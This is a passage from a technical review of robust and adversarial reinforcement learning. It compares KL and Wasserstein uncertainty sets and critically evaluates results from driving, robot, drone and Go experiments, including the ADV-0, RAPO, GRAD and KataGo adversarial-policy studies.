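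That distance is hard to choose for traffic. Moving a vehicle by 1 metre can turn a near miss into a head-on collision, while moving another by 10 metres on an empty side road may change nothing. A small move can also put a vehicle through a wall, so the ball may contain physically impossible traffic that the prior would exclude. If events also include weather and traffic lights, the designer has to decide how many metres equal heavy rain or an unlit signal. KL divergence avoids this decision because it compares only probabilities.

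A Wasserstein ball can also exaggerate the probability of rare events that the prior does contain. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in power grid planning. In its small example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 units, and a demand of 4 has a probability of 1%. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15 lets the adversary raise that probability to 8.5% by moving 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4.

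Shen and colleagues replace this distance with a weighted sum of 3% Wasserstein distance and 97% KL divergence. The KL part penalises large relative increases, and in the example the extreme event reaches only 4.79%. But much of this improvement comes from a smaller region, because the distribution they report is at a combined distance of only about 0.04 from the original. If the combined radius were also 0.15, the extreme event could reach about 10%, more than with the Wasserstein ball.

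The larger test is a fairer comparison because it sets both radii at the same statistical confidence level. On a simulated grid with five nodes, the Wasserstein ball raised the probability of an extreme event from 2.2% to 15.0%, while the combined ball raised it to 7.5%. The combined ball's plan cost 8.5% less to build and run under normal conditions. Under extreme conditions, it left almost the same demand unmet, 165 megawatt-hours a day instead of 166.

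Combining Wasserstein distance with KL divergence gives up the main advantage of Wasserstein distance, which is that it allows events outside the support of the reference distribution. Shen and colleagues prove that no distribution in their combined region can leave that support, because the KL divergence would be infinite. Their method therefore suits a planner who has already listed the important extreme events and wants to avoid overreacting to them. A designer who wants to account for a gap smaller than any on record would need a pure Wasserstein ball or a wider prior.

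### Choosing the radius

One way to choose a radius is to estimate the statistical error in the prior. Shen and colleagues do this with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw artificial data sets from the reference distribution, measure how far each one falls from it, and choose a radius that contains 95% of them. The region then allows for the chance that the records are an unrepresentative sample.

This radius shrinks as the data grow. By the chi-squared rule used earlier, 1,000 drives with three possible outcomes give a radius of 0.003 nats, and 100,000 drives give 0.00003. More records make the estimate of last year's traffic more precise, but they don't make next year's traffic any more similar to last year's. A bootstrap never draws an event that is missing from the records. The radius it gives is therefore a sensible minimum, but a poor guide to how much traffic may change after deployment.

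A designer can instead start from a judgement about which changes the policy should withstand. Suppose that the prior gives a dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the designer wants to cover cities where it occurs in 1% of drives. The required radius is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.036 nats

If the prior underestimates the probability of the manoeuvre by a factor of ten, the radius rises only to 0.059 nats. A large error in a small probability therefore matters much less than wrongly setting it to zero. The calculation assumes the rest of the traffic stays the same, so the designer should add some allowance for other changes.

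A third approach changes the radius during training. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) starts with a small KL ball around the next-state distribution and enlarges it as the policy improves. Each update raises the radius in proportion to its distance from a target and lowers it in proportion to the temperature from the dual formula, which measures how much return the policy would lose if the region grew slightly. A fragile policy therefore gets more time to learn before the adversary becomes stronger.

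The radius stops rising when the two parts balance, which can happen below the target. The schedule makes training against a large region easier, but the designer still has to choose the target, based on statistical error or judgement.

### What too large a radius costs

Satheesh and colleagues compared their schedule with ordinary PPO and with a large radius fixed from the start, testing the policies on simulated robots with altered physical properties. Each cell gives two average returns, the first for changes of up to 10% and the second for changes of up to 50%.

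| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Large fixed radius | Radius raised during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,468 / 386 | 1,517 / 478 | 2,339 / 935 |
| Walker2d | 1,625 / 611 | 477 / 293 | 2,015 / 636 |
| Humanoid | 133 / 127 | 132 / 128 | 216 / 215 |
| Hopper | 1,083 / 416 | 529 / 267 | 1,280 / 474 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the large fixed radius was worse than no robust training at all, even under the larger changes. The schedule did much better on the same robots, which suggests that the fixed radius mainly made learning harder, though some loss is normal when a policy prepares for conditions that never occur. Satheesh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a large region makes the policy's estimates of future return too pessimistic and can destabilise training. The improvement on Humanoid is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 100 points or more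 on either side of the average.

A large radius also requires more data. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples a learner needs when a KL ball surrounds the next-state distribution for every state and action. The number depends on p, the smallest positive probability in the prior. If the radius is below both p and (1 − γ)², robust learning needs about as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. At γ = 0.99, (1 − γ)² is 0.0001 nats per step, or 0.009 nats over a 90-step drive. For much of the range above that, the minimum number of samples grows at least with the square of the radius divided by p.

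If the rarest possible next state has probability p, the adversary can make any possible next state certain once the radius reaches ln(1/p). When p is one in a million, that radius is 13.8 nats. At or above this radius, the best policy depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities under the prior. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p for each action in each state, because it has to see the rarest outcomes to know that they exist. In the one-in-a-million case, that is on the order of a million samples for each.

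## How do trained policies fare against adversaries and conditions they have not met?

In driving and robot tests, policies trained against an adversary usually cope better with unfamiliar attacks, hard recorded scenes and altered physics than policies trained on ordinary data. The improvement is consistent but moderate, and ADV-0's policies still crash in more than a quarter of drives in its own adversarial traffic. Hardly any of these tests measure how far the new conditions are from the training distribution. Experiments with Go also show that a test can miss serious weaknesses when nobody trains a new opponent against the finished policy.

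### ADV-0 in five kinds of traffic

The main experiments in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compare five ways of training a driving policy. Nie and colleagues combined each method with six learning algorithms and five random seeds, producing 150 policies. They trained all of them on the same 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others.

Two of the test adversaries are new here. The hand-written adversary uses no neural network. It bends the path of a nearby vehicle into a smooth curve that cuts in on the ego vehicle or brakes in front of it. SAGE is a generator fine-tuned to balance danger against realism, and none of the policies trained against it. The table gives crash rates averaged over the six algorithms, with one column for each way of training:

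| Test traffic | Recorded traffic only | Hand-written adversary | CAT | ADV-0, original generator | ADV-0, fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Hand-written adversary | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 31.7% | 28.9% |

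The full version of ADV-0 has the lowest crash rate in every row. In the hand-written adversary's traffic, its policies crashed less often than policies trained against that adversary, and the same holds for CAT.

Averaged over the five kinds of traffic, ADV-0 beat CAT with all six algorithms, by 2.6 to 5.5 points. A single comparison would prove little, because results vary by 2 to 4 points between seeds, about as much as the gap between the two methods. CAT did better in some individual comparisons. With TD3, for instance, ADV-0's policies crashed in 18.7% of recorded scenes and CAT's in 16.0%.

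The absolute rates are less certain than the ranking. With 100 test scenes, a crash rate of 24% has a sampling error of about 4 points, and running more seeds doesn't reduce it because the scenes stay the same. Nie and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set for choosing the best checkpoints. If they used the 100 test scenes to choose them, all the crash rates are somewhat too low.

### Better driving or more resistance to attack?

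A policy can do well under attack because attacks hurt it less, or because it drives better in any traffic. The average returns help to separate the two:

| Training | Return in recorded traffic | Return in ADV-0's attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 42.9 | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| Hand-written adversary | 42.8 | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| CAT | 46.5 | 40.7 | 5.8 |
| ADV-0, fine-tuned generator | 49.6 | 44.6 | 5.0 |

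Under attack, ADV-0's policies score 7.8 points higher than policies trained only on recorded traffic, but they already lead by 6.6 points without attacks. Attacks lower the scores of ADV-0's policies by 5.0 points, compared with 6.1 for policies trained on recorded traffic, so the gain in resistance is real but small. Policies trained against the hand-written adversary lose the fewest points under attack, although they score lower overall.

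In theory, an equilibrium policy normally gives up some return under the prior in exchange for a better worst case, as the half-and-half policy did in mild traffic. Contrary to that expectation, ADV-0's policies did better in recorded traffic than policies trained only on it.

A likely explanation is that a policy overfits when trained on only 400 recorded scenes, and that an adversary helps by turning each scene into many different ones. Nie and colleagues report that fine-tuning the generator narrows the gap between training and test performance, which fits this explanation. If it is right, much of ADV-0's benefit comes from varied training data and would appear even if training came nowhere near an equilibrium.

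Tests with two motion planners point more towards resistance to attack. Nie and colleagues used ADV-0 to fine-tune PlanTF and SMART, networks that had learned to plan a car's path by imitating human drivers. PlanTF's crash rate fell only slightly in recorded traffic, from 22.0% to 19.9%, but fell from 42.0% to 29.3% under ADV-0's attacks. It also fell against two adversaries that were not used in the fine-tuning, from 40.7% to 30.5% against SAGE and from 35.2% to 24.6% against the hand-written adversary. SMART improved by similar amounts.

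The planner experiment, however, lacks a control in which the same planners are fine-tuned with the same reward in recorded traffic. Fine-tuning rewarded progress and heavily penalised collisions, which imitation of human drivers had not done explicitly, so some of the improvement may come from that reward rather than from the attacks.

### How unfamiliar were the attacks?

Nie and colleagues don't report the KL divergence of any test traffic from the prior, but how each adversary works gives some idea of it. CAT's candidates and ADV-0's prior both come from DenseTNT, so choosing among 32 independent draws would put CAT's attacks at most 2.5 nats from that network's distribution. These attacks are new to ADV-0's policies only in how CAT selects them.

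The test traffic labelled "ADV-0" seems to come from the original generator as well. Its average returns and costs are identical to those that the paper gives, in a separate comparison, for the adversary without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned adversary is harsher:

| Ego policy's training | Return against the original generator | Return against the fine-tuned generator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, original generator | 41.0 | 39.0 | −4.9% |
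| ADV-0, fine-tuned generator | 44.6 | 43.5 | −2.5% |

Policies trained against a changing generator lose about half as much against the stronger generator. The difference is in the expected direction, but a loss of 1.1 points is within the variation between seeds. The comparison doesn't include crash rates, so the 28.9% in the first table applies only to the milder attacks.

Even the fine-tuned generators don't seem to exploit the weaknesses of a particular policy. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned six of them, each alongside a different learning algorithm, and tested them all on a PPO policy trained on recorded traffic. The crash rates ranged only from 39.1% to 42.0%, and the generator fine-tuned alongside PPO produced the lowest. Such general-purpose attacks are useful for training, but they are a weaker test than an adversary tailored to the policy.

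The hand-written adversary is the best candidate for a test outside the trust region, because its curves don't come from DenseTNT, which may assign some of them almost no probability. ADV-0's policies had a crash rate 9.3 points lower against this adversary than policies trained only on recorded traffic, an improvement as large as the one against CAT.

But the robustness tests may have used a mild version of the hand-written adversary. It made a PPO policy trained on recorded traffic crash in 69.6% of drives in the paper's comparison of attack generators, and in 38.1% in the robustness tests. The two sets of results agree to within 1.5 percentage points for ADV-0, CAT and SAGE, and Nie and colleagues don't explain why they differ for the hand-written adversary.

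### Difficult scenes from real recordings

Generated attacks can be unrealistic, so Nie and colleagues also searched another 500 recorded scenes for naturally dangerous ones. They looked for the critical times to collision and rare clusters described earlier, as well as hard braking or jerky motion and a post-encroachment time below 1 second. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there.

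The table shows the share of drives with a near miss, meaning the ego vehicle came within half a metre of another vehicle, or within one second of hitting it, without colliding. The other vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle. The numbers of scenes were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Feature of the scene | Scenes | ADV-0 | Hand-written adversary | CAT | Recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
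| Short time to collision | 37 | 65% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| Short post-encroachment time | 17 | 75% | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Hard braking or jerky motion | 16 | 55% | 63% | 85% | 85% |
| Rare cluster | 26 | 59% | 68% | 73% | 82% |
| Average of the four | | 63% | 74% | 83% | 90% |

ADV-0 has the lowest near-miss rate in every category, but near misses alone are a poor measure of safety. A drive that ends in a crash doesn't count as a near miss, so a policy could in principle improve its score by turning near misses into crashes. The paper gives no crash rates for these scenes. With a near-miss rate of 63%, up to 37% of drives could have ended in a crash, compared with at most 10% when the rate is 90%.

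Other measures suggest that this did not happen. ADV-0's policies spent 34% of the time in situations where only braking harder than 6 m/s² could prevent a collision, compared with 45% for CAT and 70% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. They also drove more smoothly. However, the comparison uses fewer than 100 scenes, and the average gives a group of 16 scenes as much weight as a group of 37.

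Keeping only the scenes with a given feature moves the distribution by ln(1/p) nats, where p is the feature's original share. The four features in this test occur in 3.2% to 7.4% of the 500 scenes, so each category lies 2.6 to 3.4 nats from the full set. That shift is substantial but stays within the support of the recordings. ADV-0's adversary cannot change the mix of scenes, so an equilibrium of its game would not guarantee the result on this test.

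Nie and colleagues repeated the test with the other vehicles following their recorded paths. ADV-0's near-miss rate was 61%, close to the 63% with reactive traffic. Reactive traffic, in which every vehicle can leave its recorded path, is formally at an infinite distance from the prior, yet the policies performed about the same in it.

The biggest limitation is that the prior, the training scenes, the 100 test scenes and the dangerous scenes all come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Testing on held-out scenes shows that a policy has not merely memorised its training set, but it can't show how the policy would drive in a city with different driving habits and road layouts, or in events that the dataset doesn't contain.

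### Robots with altered physics

Robot experiments can place a test outside the training range more precisely, because the experimenter sets the simulator's physical parameters numerically. Kim and Sreenath did this for RAPO, their method for training against KL balls. Besides tilting the next state towards bad outcomes, RAPO keeps an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. It reweights them by the Gibbs formula, using the policy's estimated value in each simulator as the return, and searches for the temperature at which the reweighting reaches a set KL budget. Training therefore concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst, but reweighting cannot add new simulators to the ensemble.

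In the main experiment, the two-legged Walker2d had to walk with its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque scaled to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. Kim and Sreenath counted 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. Beyond it, ordinary PPO's return collapsed, and domain randomisation only slowed the decline. Pinto and colleagues' force adversary gave unstable results. EPOpt, which trains on the simulators where the policy does worst, produced stable but cautious policies. RAPO's return stayed close to PPO's inside the range and fell only a little at the extremes.

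RAPO, domain randomisation and PPO ranked in the same order on three other simulated robots. Removing either of RAPO's two components weakened it outside the range, and removing both weakened it most. Increasing the ensemble from 4 to 16 simulators raised the normalised return on the four-legged Ant from 0.50 to 0.62, but larger ensembles gave little further improvement. The paper doesn't separately state the range of the training ensemble. If the ensemble extended beyond 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO had already encountered some of the supposedly new conditions in training.

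The ranges are clearer in the second experiment, in which a simulated drone had to move a payload on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used payloads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The new conditions doubled both maximums, to 0.5 kg and 1 metre, and doubled the range of random forces on the drone.

| Method | Tracking error, training conditions | Tracking error, new conditions | Crashes, new conditions |
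|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Force adversary | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO's tracking error rose by about a quarter, while PPO's more than doubled. The errors cover only flights without a crash, which favours the methods that crashed often, so RAPO's real advantage is probably larger than the table shows. The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 flights, but 20 flights cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 flights, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, which is clearly better than PPO's rate but not clearly better than domain randomisation's.

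This is the best evidence here that robustness can extend past the support of the training distribution. KL theory doesn't predict it, because a 0.5 kg payload has zero probability in training and KL divergence doesn't account for how similar that payload is to the ones in training. The policy probably copes because a heavier payload pulls on the drone in much the same way as a lighter one, only harder, so a policy that can handle the heaviest training payloads has already learned most of what it needs.

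The kind of variation in training also matters. Policies trained against a force adversary crashed twice as often as those trained with domain randomisation, even though only the adversary targeted weaknesses. Pushing the drone gives the policy no practice with a heavier load, whereas randomly varying the load does.

### Attacks that persist over time

An attack can be new to a policy and still lie within the permitted set. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, studied attackers that distort a robot's observations or actions by at most ε at each step. A standard attacker can reverse the distortion from one step to the next, but real disturbances, such as wind, tend to persist. Liang and colleagues therefore also limited how much the distortion may change between steps. They usually set this second limit to ε/5, so a full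 reversal takes ten steps.

Every persistent attack also obeys the limit set for standard attacks, so a policy's true worst case against persistent attacks can't be worse than against standard ones. Yet policies trained with WocaR-RL, an established robust method, kept their balance under standard attacks and tended to fall to one side under persistent ones.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra limit makes the attacker's search easier. With fewer options to explore, a learning attacker is more likely to discover that steady pressure in one direction topples the robot. The standard attacker could have applied the same pressure but didn't find that strategy. Such a failure lies inside the region where the policy was supposed to be robust, although it looks like poor generalisation to a new kind of attack.

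GRAD keeps a population of ego policies and a population of adversaries. It plays every ego policy against every adversary, records the results in a table, and solves that table as a small zero-sum game. It then trains a new policy for each side against the other side's equilibrium mixture and adds each new policy to its side's population.

The brake-or-swerve game shows how this prevents cycling. Suppose the populations start with one policy that brakes and one adversary that stops the lead car. In the first round, the ego side adds a policy that swerves, and the solution of the small game becomes "always swerve". In the second round, the adversary adds the cut-in. The table now covers the full game, and the solution is to brake half the time and swerve half the time, with a value of 4. Because the population keeps both policies, it doesn't lose braking when it learns to swerve, as plain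 alternating training does each time.

Liang and colleagues prove that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium in games of limited length with a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof doesn't cover their robots, which have continuous actions. In the worst case, the method converges only after the populations include every possible strategy.

GRAD's test procedure is more demanding than ADV-0's. For five simulated robots, the GRAD paper reports each finished policy's return under the strongest of the new attackers trained from scratch against it. It also reports the policy with median robustness across ten training seeds instead of the best one. Under these conditions, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods against both persistent and standard attacks.

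*Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (2025) also replaces the single worst adversary with a distribution over adversaries. It argues that a search for one worst case is too optimistic when it misses the real worst case and too pessimistic when the permitted set contains implausible attacks. The method trains the policy to raise a low quantile of its returns under that distribution, and the paper reports better robustness than earlier methods. Since a quantile ignores how bad the results below it are, a high value at that quantile doesn't imply a high floor on the average return.

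### New opponents for a Go program

Go provides a test against an opponent that adapts. KataGo, a Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays ordinary Go badly. Its most effective strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to protect until it is too late. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

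KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second defence repeatedly trained an attacker and then retrained the Go program against it, much as ADV-0 does, and the third changed the network's architecture. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were again variations on the ring.

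These attacks used only legal moves, which KataGo's training opponents could also have played. An equilibrium player that took each colour equally often would win at least half of its games against any opponent. KataGo lost 97% of its games against these attacks, so it was very far from equilibrium, despite years of training and superhuman results against everyone else. The later experiments indicate that retraining against known attacks may not remove the underlying weakness.

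Go is only indirect evidence about control. The attacker could play any legal move, whereas ADV-0's adversary is penalized for departing from ordinary traffic. It could also consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves, and few road users will study a particular car's software so closely. One blunder can decide a game of Go, but a car can often still brake after a mistake. On the other hand, a Go program sees the whole board and has an exact simulator of the game, which makes robustness easier to achieve than on the road. The 97% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a car would crash. The lesson that carries over is that a policy with strong results against existing opponents can still do very badly in the worst case.

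### A more decisive test

A better test of ADV-0 would use new adversaries, as the Go and GRAD experiments did, and measure how far each one is from the prior. The tester would freeze policies from several training methods, including one trained only on recorded traffic, then train new adversaries against each policy at several temperatures to cover a range of distances.

The tester can measure the distance by drawing trajectories from the new adversary and averaging ln(Q(y)/P(y)). The tester should switch off the selection among 32 candidates for this measurement, because that selection moves the traffic further from the prior by an amount that is hard to calculate. The returns should come from full simulation with an ego policy that can react, not from the proxy.

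This would produce a plot of return against distance for each policy. Two results from the theory can reveal errors in it. The first tests whether the original adversary was the best reply. Suppose that adversary lies 1 nat from the prior and holds the policy to a return of 45, at a temperature of 10. If it was the best reply, no adversary at 2 nats can push the return below 35. A new adversary that pushes it to 30 at that distance shows that the original was not the best reply and that the policy's supposed guarantee was too high.

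The other check uses the convexity of the worst-case curve. Suppose the search finds lowest returns of 40 at 1 nat, 38 at 2 nats and 20 at 3 nats. The true worst case at 2 nats is then at most 30, the average of 40 and 20, so the search at 2 nats needs to continue.

Comparing the curves would also distinguish better driving from greater resistance to attacks. If ADV-0's curve ran parallel to that of the policy trained only on recorded traffic, its advantage would be better driving in general. If the gap widened with distance, training against the adversary would have improved the policy's resistance to attacks specifically. If the gap closed soon after the training adversary's distance, the extra robustness would end near the edge of the training region.

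The training time is moderate. Four policies, five temperatures and three starting networks make 60 adversaries, which would take 84 hours to train on the same hardware if each takes the 1.4 hours that fine-tuning added to an ADV-0 run. The drives need more careful planning, because reliably telling a crash rate of 28.9% from one of 33.2% requires about 1,800 independent drives per policy, and thus many more than 100 scenes. Some of those scenes should come from a data set that was not used to train the prior or the policies.

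Events outside the prior's support can't go on the same plot, because their distance is infinite. For these, the tester can vary one physical quantity at a time, as in the robot experiments. Examples include tyre grip, the gap a vehicle leaves when it cuts in, and the number of vehicles that depart from their recorded paths. Each sweep should start well inside the training range and continue until the policy fails, to show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly.
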